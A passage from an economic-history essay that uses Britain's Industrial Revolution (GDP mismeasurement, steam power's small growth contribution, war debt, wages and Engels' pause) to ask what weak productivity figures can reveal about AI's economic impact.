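| Possible error | Share of economy | Missed growth in that part (% a year) | Addition to GDP growth (points a year) |
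|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Light | 4% | 3.6 | 0.14 |
| Cotton, if Cuenca Esteban is right | 5% | 2.6 | 0.13 |
| A wider group of improving goods | 10% | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| Nordhaus's low estimate, 1800–1992 | All | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Nordhaus's high estimate, 1800–1992 | All | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Needed to restore the old figure | All | 1.08 | 1.08 |

Nordhaus's high estimate would be enough. But it implies an income of 25 cents a day, and it depends on goods such as modern transport and medicine that nobody could buy in 1830. A better guess for Britain adds the cotton error and the wider group together, which would raise GDP growth to about 2.1%. Unmeasured quality alone would raise growth to 2.7% only if 30% of the economy had improved at the long-run rate for light. That is hard to believe, because most families spent more than half their income on food.

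The same half a point is much larger relative to productivity growth. If output grew 0.49 points faster than the estimates show, and capital and hours grew no faster, then output per hour grew by 0.78% a year instead of 0.29%, and TFP by 0.68% instead of 0.19%. So measurement error could plausibly have hidden more than half of Britain's productivity growth. Even then, TFP growth would be only about half of Feinstein's older estimate of 1.3%.

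Nor would finding such an error vindicate the old estimates, because Deane and Cole's method missed improvements in quality too.

GDP growth can also overstate how much richer the British became, because GDP counts every yard of exported cloth as output, however little it earns. Harley cites calculations that the price of British exports relative to imports fell by nearly half between 1800 and 1850. Foreign buyers therefore received a large part of the benefit from cheap cotton, and Britain's purchasing power grew less than its output.

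### Free services and the value of AI to its users

GDP was never meant to measure everything people value. The economic historian Tim Leunig gives the example of a faster railway journey. If trains save leisure travellers time they value at $1 billion, the travellers are better off by that amount, but national income need not rise by as much.

A free chatbot has a similar effect. Suppose someone used to pay a translator $50 to translate a family letter, and now a chatbot does it free. Spending on translation falls by $50, though the person has the same letter in English and $50 to spend on something else. Statistical agencies could track the price of a translated letter, as Nordhaus tracked the price of light, and record its fall to zero, but they rarely price finished tasks this way.

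The problem is narrower for AI that businesses use. If a bank uses AI to answer customers' questions at lower cost, the saving should eventually appear in its profits, its prices or the number of customers it serves. GDP can still leave out improvements in service, but it doesn't leave out the whole benefit just because customers pay nothing for the chatbot.

The available estimates of how much free services would add to growth are small. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, cite a 2017 study which found that counting free online content would have raised US GDP growth by about 0.03 points a year from 1995 to 2014, when growth averaged 2.5%. Work from 2019 that also tried to value services such as Facebook found larger additions, of tenths of a point. These estimates predate the spread of AI chatbots, which may be worth more to their users than earlier free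 services.

For the statistics to miss one percentage point of growth in a $30 trillion economy, about the size of the United States, uncounted value would have to rise by $300 billion in a year, or about $1,100 for each of 270 million adults. To miss another point the following year, they would have to leave out a further increase of similar size, because growth depends on how much value rises, not on its level.

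Mismeasurement can explain a slowdown only if the statistics miss more growth than they did before, which is its main weakness as an explanation for weak growth. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, considered whether it explained the fall in US labour productivity growth from 2.8% a year in 1995–2004 to 1.3% in 2005–2016. They agreed that GDP leaves out many benefits of smartphones and social networks, but earlier statistics also left out the benefits of earlier inventions. To explain the slowdown, the yearly error would have had to grow by 1.5 percentage points. Four studies with different methods and data had concluded that mismeasurement was not the main cause.

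### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson developed the productivity J-curve to describe a different measurement problem. A firm that adopts AI must often redesign its work, retrain its staff and clean up its data. This spending resembles investment because it costs money now and pays off later, but national accounts treat most of it as a running cost. Statisticians therefore count the hours spent on reorganisation without counting what those hours produce.

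A hypothetical firm has 100 workers, each of whom normally produces one unit of output a year. In the second year, ten of them spend their time reorganising the firm around AI instead of making things to sell. In the third year, all 100 work in ordinary production again, and the new methods let them produce 102 units.

| Year | Output for sale | Uncounted investment | Full output | Measured productivity growth | True productivity growth |
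|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | – | – |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 100 | −10% | 0% |
| 3 | 102 | 0 | 102 | +13% | +2% |

Measured productivity dips and then rises sharply, which gives the curve its J shape. By the third year both measures are 2% above where they started. Growth accounting is still slightly wrong then, because it counts the extra two units as TFP when they are the return on an investment of ten.

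The J-curve could explain a few disappointing years, but it can't easily explain decades of them. If a firm spends the same share of its effort on reorganisation every year, its measured productivity is too low but grows at the right rate. For the statistics to understate growth by one percentage point every year, uncounted investment must rise by about 1% of GDP each year. After ten years it would take up about a tenth of the economy, and by then the early projects should have begun to raise measured output.

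British cotton firms also made investments of this kind. When they petitioned the government for protection from Indian imports in 1787, they described men and women "trained to the business, at great expense". But such spending cannot account for the gap between the old growth figures and the new. If GDP had really grown by 2.7% a year between 1800 and 1830, and uncounted investment had started from nothing and made up the whole difference, that investment would have had to reach 27% of everything Britain produced by 1830.

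### Mokyr's charge and the limits of measurement error

In a 2018 article on the past and future of innovation, Mokyr told economists to wean themselves off "TFP-fetishism". Jonathan Haskel's notes on the article, *Slow productivity growth* (2025), quote the argument at length. Mokyr wrote that GDP, from which economists calculate TFP, was designed for "a wheat-and-steel economy", and services now account for 70–80% of value added. He found it plausible that mismeasurement had worsened over the previous two decades, as variety increased along with quality. The mismeasurement explanation depends on this claim, but Mokyr offered it as an intuition, and the studies that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite are evidence against it.

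This criticism applies less to the British estimates, because Britain in 1800 grew wheat, smelted iron and spun cotton, and was much closer to the kind of economy that GDP suits. Mokyr also suggested that older productivity figures are too high because producers used up clean air and other parts of the environment without paying for them. In his example, a wind farm replaces a fossil-fuel power station and raises the cost of electricity from 15 to 15.5 cents per unit. Measured TFP falls by about 3%, even though the wind farm avoids climate damage that nobody had counted. Applying the same reasoning to the coal smoke of the early 19th century would lower the estimates of Britain's growth.

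Erdil and Besiroglu, then at the research group Epoch AI, asked whether measurement error could hide a much larger change. They define explosive growth as a rise in world output of more than 30% in a year, and they think official figures would probably show it. They think agencies would have good reason to improve their methods as the economy changed, and larger budgets to do it with. Random errors could push the measured rate up or down, but would not systematically lower it.

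They also point to studies of rich countries in which later, better-informed GDP estimates were not systematically higher than the first ones. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because early and revised estimates can both leave out the same new goods, and comparing them will not reveal the omission.

The argument from size is stronger. For growth of 30% to appear as 3%, statisticians would have to miss 27 percentage points a year, about nineteen times Nordhaus's high estimate of the error. But errors of a few tenths of a point could hide or exaggerate AI's effect on productivity so far. The recent rise in US productivity growth that Syverson discusses is only 0.7 points a year, and AI may have caused just part of it.

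## Why did the great inventions add so little to national growth?

The great inventions added little to national growth mainly because the industries they transformed were a small part of the British economy, so even very fast growth there raised the national total only slightly. Steam power mattered even less before 1830, because most firms had cheaper ways to drive their machinery or didn't use machinery at all. In 1984 the economic historian Jeffrey Williamson argued instead that the government borrowed so much for its wars with France that it left too little money for private investment.

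### Why a small industry barely moves the total

An industry's contribution to GDP growth is its share of GDP multiplied by its own growth rate. National growth is the sum of these contributions:

$$g = s_1 g_1 + s_2 g_2 + \dots + s_n g_n$$

A new industry that makes up 1% of an economy and grows by 8% a year at first adds only 0.08 percentage points to national growth. If it keeps growing at that rate while the rest of the economy grows by 1% a year, and relative prices stay the same, it will take about 48 years to reach a fifth of the economy.

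| Year | New industry's share of GDP | Its contribution (points a year) | National growth (% a year) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1% | 0.08 | 1.07 |
| 24 | 4.8% | 0.38 | 1.34 |
| 48 | 20% | 1.6 | 2.4 |

The new industry grows at the same rate throughout. But after 24 years national growth is only about a quarter of a percentage point higher than at the start, and most of the acceleration comes in the second half of the period.

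Falling prices can make the wait much longer, because an industry's share of GDP depends on the value of its output. If the new industry's goods become 5% cheaper each year relative to everything else, its share is only about 2% after 48 years and takes about 200 years to reach 20%. If they become 6.5% cheaper each year, its share never rises.

British cotton faced this problem. Harley (2013) notes in *British and European Industrialization* that by the early 19th century the price of coarse cotton yarn had fallen to about a third of its mid-18th-century level. Spinners therefore had to sell three times as much coarse yarn to bring in the same money. They sold far more than that, so cotton's share of the economy grew, but much more slowly than the quantity of yarn. Crafts cites figures showing that textiles, metals and machine-making together still employed only 13.4% of workers in 1851.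 Farming, most services and many older manufacturing trades had changed little.

The same rule applies to productivity if we replace an industry's output growth with its TFP growth. Economists then usually weight the industry by its total sales relative to GDP, because a spinner who makes cheaper yarn also lowers costs for the weaver who buys it.

### How much steam added

Crafts used this kind of accounting to measure what steam added to labour productivity growth. The calculation for 1800 to 1830, in the version that the *Economic Journal* published in 2004, has three steps:

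1. Steam horsepower in Britain rose from 35,000 to 165,000, or 5.3% a year. The number of workers grew too, so horsepower per worker rose by 3.9% a year.
2. Steam engines earned about 0.4% of national income. Multiplying 3.9 by 0.004 gives 0.016 percentage points a year, which is the contribution of capital deepening.
3. Steam power also became cheaper to produce, but Crafts found clear progress only in Cornwall, where by the early 1830s better engines were saving £84,300 worth of coal a year. That was 0.02% of GDP, or about 0.001 points a year when spread over three decades.

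Together these add up to 0.017 points a year, which Crafts rounds to 0.02. Output per hour grew by only 0.29% a year in the same period, so steam contributed about 6% of that growth. Steam horsepower was growing quickly, but from such a low base that engines still made up only about 1.5% of Britain's capital stock in 1830.

Crafts repeated the calculation for later periods and added railways and steamships. The table gives the results in percentage points of annual labour productivity growth.

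| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | All steam |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

An earlier paper by Crafts, from 2002, had even lower figures for the first two periods: 0.004 points for 1760–1800 and 0.008 for 1800–1830, followed by 0.24 for 1830–1860. The figure for 1800–1830 doubled mainly because Crafts raised the estimate of the engines' income share from 0.2% to 0.4%. The published figures are the ones to use, though the difference is too small to affect any conclusion about growth before 1830. (The 2019 paper by Crafts gives averages for 1760–1830 but appears to swap them. Steam added about 0.014 points to labour productivity growth, of which 0.003 came from TFP.)

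Railways show how the share-times-growth rule applies to a single technology over time. Between 1830 and 1850, railway capital per worker grew by 22.8% a year, but railway profits were only 0.6% of GDP, so capital deepening in railways added 0.14 percentage points a year to growth. After 1870, profits were 2.7% of GDP, but Britain had already built most of its main lines and railway capital per worker was growing by only 0.4% a year, so capital deepening added 0.01 points. Railways contributed most between 1850 and 1870, when they were already fairly large and still improving quickly.

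Even at its peak, steam added only 0.41 percentage points to Britain's annual growth, less than the 0.68 points that computers and communications equipment added in the United States between 1974 and 1990.

### Why so few firms bought engines

Many mill owners already had water power, which was cheaper than steam in most of the textile industry until the 1830s. They were still adding to it, and British water power rose from 120,000 horsepower in 1800 to 165,000 in 1830.

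Steam did not become better value during those thirty years. The table shows Crafts's figures for a textile mill near Manchester, where coal was cheap. The yearly cost includes fuel, labour, interest and wear, and no amounts are adjusted for inflation.

| | 1800 | 1830 | 1850 | 1870 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Price of an engine, per horsepower | £56 | £60 | £37 | £25 |
| Yearly cost, per horsepower | £20.4 | £20.4 | £13.4 | £8.0 |

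Other prices fell between 1800 and 1830, so steam power at an unchanged £20.4 became slightly more expensive in real terms. Mill engines hardly improved until about 1840.

The high-pressure engines of the Cornish mines saved coal, which was very expensive in Cornwall. Lancashire mill owners had less to gain from them because coal there was cheap, the engines added fixed costs, and mills needed very steady power to keep thread from breaking. Better boilers later made high pressure practical for mills, but advances in the theory of heat did not explain why it saved fuel until around 1850. Engineers then put much more effort into developing it. Limited science and metalworking therefore caused part of the delay. Early steamships burned so much coal that it took up the space they needed for cargo.

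The price of coal also depended on how far it had to travel. In *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70*, Bottomley (2024) used newspapers, trade directories and manufacturers' records to list the engines in Suffolk, a farming county with no coal mines. The county had only 16 known engines in 1837, but its steam power then doubled every six or seven years, even though high-pressure engines were not yet widely used. Bottomley links this growth to better coastal shipping, which made coal cheaper there.

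Much of the economy had no use for a fixed steam engine at any price. A shopkeeper or a domestic servant had no machinery to drive, and portable engines for farm work became common only from the 1840s. According to Crafts's figures, almost half of all steam power was still in mines and cotton mills in 1870.

### What Britain would have lost without steam

Growth accounting cannot show how much Britain would have lost without steam, because the buyers of engines would have invested their money in something else. Economic historians therefore also use another measure, called social saving, which is the extra cost of doing the same work by the next-best method:

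$$\text{social saving} = (p_{\text{old}} - p_{\text{new}}) \times q_{\text{new}}$$

Here p is the price of the work under each method and q is the amount of work done with the new method. Suppose canals charge 3 pence to move a ton of goods one mile and railways charge 2 pence. If railways carry 120 million ton-miles in a year, the social saving is 120 million pence, or £500,000 at the old rate of 240 pence to the pound. This calculation usually overstates the benefit, because people would have sent fewer goods at the canal price.

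Nick von Tunzelmann applied the method to steam in a 1978 book. He estimated that without Watt's improved engine, British national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower. At the time, the economy grew by that much in less than a month. Replacing every steam engine in the country, including the older types, would have cost about 0.2% of national income. Bruland and Smith (2013), in *Assessing the role of steam power in the first industrial revolution*, argue that these results undermine a view dating back to the Victorian historian Arnold Toynbee, that the steam engine was a main driver of Britain's industrial growth.

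Social saving corresponds to the TFP part of Crafts's accounts and leaves out capital deepening. Crafts suggests that many economists would expect the true effect to lie between the two measures. The choice hardly matters for the years before 1830, because both estimates are tiny.

Neither measure includes spillovers, the productivity gains that steam made possible in other kinds of work. These could be important for a general-purpose technology. But von Tunzelmann pointed out that inventors had originally developed all the major advances in textile machinery for sources of power other than steam. Crafts thinks spillovers became more important after 1850, when better engines delivered smoother power and encouraged larger factories.

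Bottomley objects that social saving assumes the conclusion, because it treats water and wind as possible replacements for steam in every case. From 1875 London pumped its sewage with steam engines totalling 2,528 horsepower, while a better-than-average water wheel of the period produced about 40. The city would have needed more than sixty such wheels, and Bottomley doubts that London's smaller rivers had a suitable site for even one. Water power also fell short on a much smaller scale in 1858, when the market town of Bury St Edmunds learned that its river could not raise the town's water supply, a job that then took a steam engine of only about 8 horsepower.

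Bottomley also thinks that historians have undercounted engines. The factory inspectors' return for 1870 listed 1,792 horsepower in use in Suffolk, and Bottomley found almost three times as much. Applying the Suffolk results to the whole United Kingdom gives a capacity of 3.3 million horsepower in 1870, about 60% above the previous estimate. This assumes that inspectors missed the same proportion of manufacturing engines everywhere. They may have missed a smaller proportion in Lancashire, where cotton mills, which they had been inspecting for decades, used much of the power.

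These criticisms could considerably change estimates of steam's contribution in the later 19th century, but they have much less effect on the estimates for the years before 1830. Bottomley's examples of work that only steam could do come mostly from after 1850, and Suffolk had almost no engines in 1830. Even if the engines' income share between 1800 and 1830 was 60% higher than Crafts estimated, steam's contribution would rise only from 0.02 to 0.03 percentage points a year.

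### The new industries as a group

Steam was only one of the new technologies, and Arkwright's first machines did not need it. Crafts's 2002 paper therefore also measured the combined contribution of six "modernised" sectors: cotton, wool, iron, canals, shipping and railways. The figures are percentage points of annual labour productivity growth from 1780 to 1860.

| | TFP | Capital deepening | Total |
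|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Modernised sectors | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| Rest of the economy | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Whole economy | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.78 |

The capital deepening figure comes from the growth of the six sectors' capital, which rose from £36 million to £458 million at constant prices, or 3.2% a year. That was about 2.0 percentage points a year faster than the labour force grew. This capital earned 5.9% of national income, so capital deepening contributed 5.9% of 2.0, or 0.12 percentage points a year.

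A small group of industries supplied nearly three-fifths of the growth in labour productivity. In a breakdown by Harley that Temin reprinted in 1997, cotton contributed 0.13 points of TFP growth, farming contributed 0.19, and everything outside farming and the modernised sectors contributed 0.02. In 1981 the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey had put that last figure at 0.55 and, as Harley recalls, concluded that technical progress had spread throughout the economy. When later historians lowered the estimates of total growth, most of the reduction came from these other industries, while the estimated contribution of the famous inventions fell by much less.

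The inventions' contribution to national growth was large relative to the growth of the whole economy, though small compared with the enormous growth of cotton output. Labour productivity grew a little under half a percentage point a year faster after 1780 than it had between 1700 and 1780, and the modernised sectors contributed about that much. Crafts concludes that technology could account for the whole acceleration.

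The inventions also had to offset rapid population growth, which had usually lowered wages before industrialisation. Crafts calculates that if this pattern had continued, Britain's extra population by 1820 would have cut real wages by about 25%. Instead, real wages were about 12% higher than in 1770. Some of the inventions' contribution therefore prevented a fall in living standards and does not appear as growth in output per worker.

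The figure of 0.46 points is an average over eighty years and does not describe the decades before 1830. Output per hour grew by only 0.29% a year in total between 1800 and 1830. In the 2019 accounts, about three-fifths of the growth in output per hour between 1780 and 1856 came after 1830. Railways made up more than half of the modernised sectors' capital in 1860, and Britain had no major steam railway before 1830.

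### Did war borrowing hold back investment?

Williamson (1984), in *Why Was British Growth So Slow During the Industrial Revolution?*, pointed instead to Britain's low investment, which meant that capital per worker barely rose. He blamed this on the enormous debts the government took on to fight France. If he was right, slow growth was partly due to war, and the British case is weaker evidence of how new technologies normally spread.

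Savers who buy government bonds have less to put into houses, workshops and machines, an effect economists call crowding out. Normally interest rates then rise, which encourages people to save more and softens the effect. But British law capped interest on private loans at 5% and did not cap the return on government bonds. Williamson argued that once private rates reached the cap, private borrowers could not offer more, so each extra pound of government borrowing displaced a pound of private lending. *Government Debt, War, and Crowding Out* (Clark 1999) quotes a 1759 letter in which Hoare's bank told a customer that it had stopped making loans because its depositors were moving their money into government stock.

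In 1796 the British government's net borrowing reached 15% of national income, and in the 1820s its debt was 2.3 times national income. Clark calculates that if all this debt had displaced private capital pound for pound, output in the 1820s would have been up to 23% lower. If the whole loss had built up after 1760, it would have reduced growth by about 0.4 percentage points a year. That is an upper limit, since the government already had large debts in 1760.

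Other economists disputed almost every step. Joel Mokyr and Larry Neal argued that Williamson had overstated the debt by using its face value, when bonds often sold for less. Clark found that this made little difference in the 1820s, when the debt was largest relative to national income. Mokyr and Neal also argued that foreign and Irish investors held much of the debt, in which case less of the money came out of British investment. Robert Barro objected to crowding out more generally, arguing that taxpayers who expect a debt to raise their future taxes may save more, which would replace the money the government had borrowed. Carol Heim and Philip Mirowski thought that the markets for government bonds and for private investment were too separate for government borrowing to take money from private investment. *Debt into growth* argues that the borrowing accelerated the Industrial Revolution,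 partly because it gave landowners an alternative to low-return spending on their estates and so left more workers for the new industries.

Clark tested the idea with the returns that private investors earned. If capital had become scarce, buyers of land should have been able to demand a higher return, since the legal ceiling on interest did not apply to land. Clark used sales and rents that the Charity Commission recorded for charities across England and Wales, and estimated that land returned 4.2% a year in the peaceful late 1780s and between 3.0% and 3.4% in every five-year period from 1800 to 1829. Returns on houses varied more, and the margins of error are wide, but the land figures show no sign of the shortage that Williamson's argument requires.

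Williamson was right that investment is part of the explanation. Annual growth in output per hour was 0.82 percentage points higher in 1830–1856 than in 1800–1830, and capital deepening accounted for 0.55 points of that increase. If the government had borrowed less, some of this investment might have happened earlier and brought new machines into use sooner. But a large part of the later investment went into railways, whose capital had reached £253 million by 1860. Investors could not have built that network in 1800, however little the government borrowed, because the technology did not yet exist.

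## What signs of change were visible outside the growth figures?

Nobody in 1800 had GDP figures, but buyers of fine cotton yarn knew that its price had collapsed, and travellers through Lancashire could see the towns growing. By 1830, three censuses had shown that Britain's population was growing very fast. Such growth would have driven wages down in earlier centuries, but this time it had not. Most of these changes began decades before productivity growth picked up.

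### Cotton and iron

Yarn prices were the earliest clear sign of change in the cotton trade. The table shows prices Harley collected, in pence per pound and not adjusted for inflation. Higher yarn numbers mean finer thread.

| Yarn | 1785–89 | 1795–99 | 1810–14 | 1825–27 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No. 18 | 33 | 33 | 21 | 10 |
| No. 40 | 99 | 71 | 42 | 21 |
| No. 100 | 532 | 104 | 69 | 53 |

The cost of living rose by about 30% between the late 1780s and the late 1790s, so finer yarns got cheaper while most things became more expensive. But someone who bought only coarse yarn would have paid the same in 1799 as ten years earlier, and might have noticed nothing unusual.

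British manufacturers used little more than 3 million pounds of raw cotton a year in the mid-1770s and about 280 million by the mid-1830s. Between 1770 and 1815, iron output grew by a little over 3% a year, and cotton output grew more than twice as fast. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older history of the period, reports a claim from 1806 that cotton goods already made up a third of Britain's exports by value.

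### Patents

The economist Richard Sullivan found that the number of English patents began to rise much faster around 1760. *Bennet Woodcroft and the value of English patents, 1617–1841* (Nuvolari and Tartari, 2011) reports that the first 2,000 patents took 177 years, from 1617 to 1794. The next three sets of 2,000 took 22, 14 and nine years.

A patent cost more than an average household's yearly income, so few people would have applied on a whim. But officials did not check whether inventions worked. In a sample of 2,010 British steam patents from the 19th century, 18% were for perpetual-motion machines or other devices that could not have worked. Many inventors never applied for patents at all. Even counting patents would have been laborious in 1800, because inventors filed their descriptions in three London offices and there was no good catalogue.

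To separate important patents from trivial ones, Nuvolari and Tartari used an index from the 1850s that lists where technical and legal publications had discussed each patent. Watt's 1769 patent has 20 references, while a minor improvement to the Newcomen engine has two. They compared each patent with others of its period, because more journals existed to discuss later patents. Half of the top 0.5% of patents dated from 1794 or earlier, while half of all patents dated from 1823 or earlier. They concluded that the major inventions came first and raised productivity only after many smaller inventions had improved them.

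Later work supports only part of this account. *Patterns of innovation during the Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari et al., 2021) used a new measure of patent quality and found that minor inventions clustered in time but major ones did not. In any case, nobody in 1800 could have known which patents engineers would still be discussing fifty years later.

### Towns and jobs

England had about 8% of Europe's population but accounted for about 70% of Europe's urban growth between 1750 and 1800. *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* reports that 27.5% of the English lived in towns of 5,000 or more people by 1800. Only about 40% of working men were in agriculture, compared with 65–80% in most of continental Europe. England probably didn't have many more farm workers than in 1600, but they produced most of the food for a population that had more than doubled.

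Workers moved into industry gradually. By one set of estimates, the share of workers in industry rose from about 34% in 1759 to 46% in 1851.

The Netherlands had gone through the same changes earlier. About 40% of Dutch workers were in farming in the 1670s, and 34% of the population lived in towns by 1700. The Dutch economy then stagnated for much of the 18th century, and the urban share fell. Large towns and productive farms were therefore evidence that England was rich for its time, but not that it would keep growing.

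### Why steady wages were a sign of change

Population growth rose from about 0.36% a year between 1700 and 1770 to 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820. In a farming economy, population growth that fast usually lowered real wages, because each extra worker on a fixed amount of land added less food than the one before.

The estimate by Crafts that the extra population would once have cut real wages by a quarter has three steps:

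1. Before the Industrial Revolution, the population could grow by a little under 0.5% a year without lowering real wages.
2. By 1820 the population was about 35% larger than it would have been if it had grown at that rate since 1770.
3. Each extra 1% of population used to lower real wages by about 0.7%, and 35 times 0.7 is about 25.

(Compounding the effect rather than multiplying it gives a predicted fall of 19%.) Real wages actually rose by about 12%, so in 1820 they were about 40–50% higher than the old relationship would predict.

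Crafts and Mills (2020), in *The Race Between Population and Technology*, estimated how the relationship itself had changed in England. Leaving out short-term shocks such as bad harvests, their wage equation is

$$g_w = c - \beta n$$

where $g_w$ is the growth of real wages and n is the growth of population. The term c is how fast wages would grow if the population stayed the same, and β measures how much population growth lowers them. Wages stay constant when n equals c/β. The last column of the table applies their estimates to the population growth of 1770–1820. Except for β, the figures are in per cent a year.

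| Period | c | β | Population growth that keeps wages constant | Wage growth if population grows by 1.13% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1570–1760 | 1.28 | 3.18 | 0.40 | −2.3 |
| 1761–1850 | 1.65 | 1.11 | 1.49 | +0.4 |

Between the two periods c rose by less than a third, while β fell by about two-thirds. Most of the improvement therefore came from population growth lowering wages less than before. One would expect this if more people were working in industries that did not depend on British land.

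The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Crafts and Mills could not estimate β precisely, and their figure for the years before 1760 is more than four times the 0.7 in the first calculation. When they simulated the old economy with the population pressures of the late 18th century, real wages fell by 1840 to 12% of their 1780 level. They call this unrealistic because such a collapse would have changed birth and death rates well before 1840.

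They attribute the population surge mainly to earlier and more frequent marriage and to fewer deaths from diseases such as smallpox. They estimate that without these changes, real wages would have grown by 1.15% a year between 1780 and 1840 instead of 0.15%. Their model treats population and technology as independent, so it would be wrong to the extent that a larger population encouraged or discouraged invention.

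A comparison between counties supports the same conclusion without relying on a model. Between 1770 and 1840, the population of industrial Lancashire rose about 370% and farm workers' real wages rose 23%. In rural Dorset, the population rose only 80% and farm workers' real wages fell 25%. The wage figures are rough because they use a single national price index, but an error in that index would not explain such a large gap between the counties.

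### The dispute over Engels' pause

Wages could also have stayed low because employers kept most of the gains. In 2009 the economic historian Robert Allen named the early decades of the 19th century "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who had accused industrialists of growing rich on their workers' misery. Carl Benedikt Frey's 2019 book, *The Technology Trap*, popularised the comparison between a 46% rise in output per worker from 1780 to 1840 and a rise of only 12% in real wages. Frey took this as a warning about AI.

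Crafts recalculated the comparison with the newer GDP estimates, keeping Allen's wage series. In the table, 1770 equals 100.

| | 1800 | 1820 | 1830 | 1840 | 1850 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Output per worker | 113.8 | 115.9 | 124.7 | 143.9 | 154.3 |
| Wages, adjusted for the prices of what workers bought | 109.3 | 111.6 | 114.3 | 127.1 | 148.9 |
| Wages, adjusted for the prices of what Britain produced | 104.2 | 112.2 | 124.3 | 139.8 | 165.3 |

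Until 1820, wages grew slowly mainly because output per worker grew slowly. Workers' living standards then fell behind output for about two decades, but by 1850 they had almost caught up.

The last row matters for how national income was divided. Cotton goods became much cheaper while food did not, so a mill worker's wage might rise greatly when measured in yarn but little when measured in bread. Allen adjusted wages for the prices workers paid and found that labour's share of national income fell from 56.5% in 1770 to 44.4% in 1860. Crafts later adjusted them for the prices of British output and found almost no change, from 61.0% to 60.2%. In Crafts's estimates, the share going to profits rose from 17.2% to 31.3%, but landlords' share fell by about as much.

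Other historians' wage series further weaken the case for a pause. They show real wages rising by 35% or 46.5% between 1780 and 1840, while output per worker rose by about 38%. Crafts saw no good reason to prefer those series, so the argument does not depend on them.

Some workers suffered severe losses even while averages were stable. Britain had 37,000 handloom weavers in 1780 and 240,000 in 1820, because cheap yarn gave them more to weave. Their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805, but fell back to 75 pence by 1830 as power looms spread. By 1850 only 43,000 weavers were left. Someone judging the new machines by their effect on weavers could have concluded in 1800 that they created well-paid work, and in 1830 that they destroyed it.

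### Which signs came first

In the current growth accounts, output per hour began to grow much faster after 1830. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) dates the change somewhat earlier, estimating that productivity grew by 2% a decade between 1600 and 1800 and by 5% a decade between 1810 and 1860. The table uses 1830 as the dividing line, but every sign marked "before" had already begun to appear by 1810.

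| Sign | When it appeared | Before or with faster productivity growth | Closest AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| More patents | From about 1760 | Before | The number of AI patents and research papers |
| Cheaper yarn | From the 1780s | Before | The price of having a model complete a fixed task |
| Rising cotton output | From the 1770s | Before | The amount of text and code that models produce |
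| Rising iron output | 1770–1815 | Before | The production of AI chips |
| Growing towns | Throughout the 18th century | Before | The clustering of AI firms in a few cities |
| A smaller share of workers in farming | Largely by 1800 | Before | Workers moving out of jobs that AI can do |
| Fast population growth without lower wages | 1770–1820 | Before | Living standards holding up as a country ages and has fewer workers |
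| A flood of smaller inventions | Mostly after 1820 | With | New products and small improvements built on existing models |
| Faster growth in real wages | After 1830 | With | Pay rising faster across the economy |

### What Smith, Malthus and Ricardo missed

People in the cotton trade knew something unusual was happening, though their accounts described only that trade. Manufacturers petitioning for protection in 1787 told the government they had "mechanical powers capable of bringing forward immense quantities of goods". William Radcliffe, who came from a weaving family, later called the years from 1788 to 1803 the "golden age of this great trade". He recalled that a father could earn 8 to 10½ shillings a week at the loom in 1770, while whole families later brought home 40 to 120 shillings.

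Wrigley, in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, argues that the leading economists of the period, Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, were unaware of the Industrial Revolution and thought that a transformation of the whole economy was impossible. They reasoned that nearly all production depended on land. People needed fields for food, sheep needed pasture, and ironmakers needed forests for charcoal. Growth would increase competition for land until returns on new investment fell and growth stopped. Ricardo blamed "the laws of nature, which have limited the productive powers of the land".

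Wrigley considers Malthus's account of the limit on growth a good one for economies that got their materials and heat from plants and animals. It became less accurate as Britain used more coal, which let ironmakers expand without planting more trees. The limit was already weakening in Britain when Malthus published the *Essay on Population* in 1798.

History also seemed to support the economists. Smith saw Britain as following the Netherlands, where growth had stalled. Daily life after the Napoleonic Wars did not suggest that a lasting improvement had begun, either. Economics Observatory's *What's the historical context for Britain's low productivity growth?* dates the main rise in productivity growth to about 1820, a time of economic slump, poverty and unrest. Because earlier periods of growth had always ended, Wrigley thinks historians should focus more on why this one continued than on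 how it began.

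## What can weak growth figures prove about a technology?

Weak growth figures prove little about a technology unless we know how often important technologies produce them. Britain between 1760 and 1830 is one case where a very important group of technologies produced weak figures. But unimportant technologies almost always produce them, so how much we can learn from weak figures depends on how much less often important technologies do.

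### A worked example

Let T mean that a technology is transformative, O that it is ordinary, and W that the growth figures are weak in its early years. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives

$$\frac{P(T \mid W)}{P(O \mid W)} \;=\; \frac{P(T)}{P(O)} \times \frac{P(W \mid T)}{P(W \mid O)}$$

The left side is the odds, after seeing the weak figures, that the technology is transformative. The first fraction on the right is the odds before seeing them. The last fraction is how likely weak figures are if the technology is transformative, divided by how likely they are if it is not.

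Suppose someone starts at 50%. They think weak early figures have a probability of 0.8 if the technology is transformative, because big technologies usually take a long time to pay off, and 0.95 if it is ordinary. (The second number is below 1 because productivity sometimes jumps for unrelated reasons.) All these numbers are invented. Their belief after seeing weak figures is

$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.95} \approx 46\%$$

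So the figures have hardly mattered. Now suppose the technology is spreading so fast that, if it were transformative, it would probably have raised productivity already. The 0.8 might then fall to 0.3, and the answer becomes

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.95} = 24\%$$

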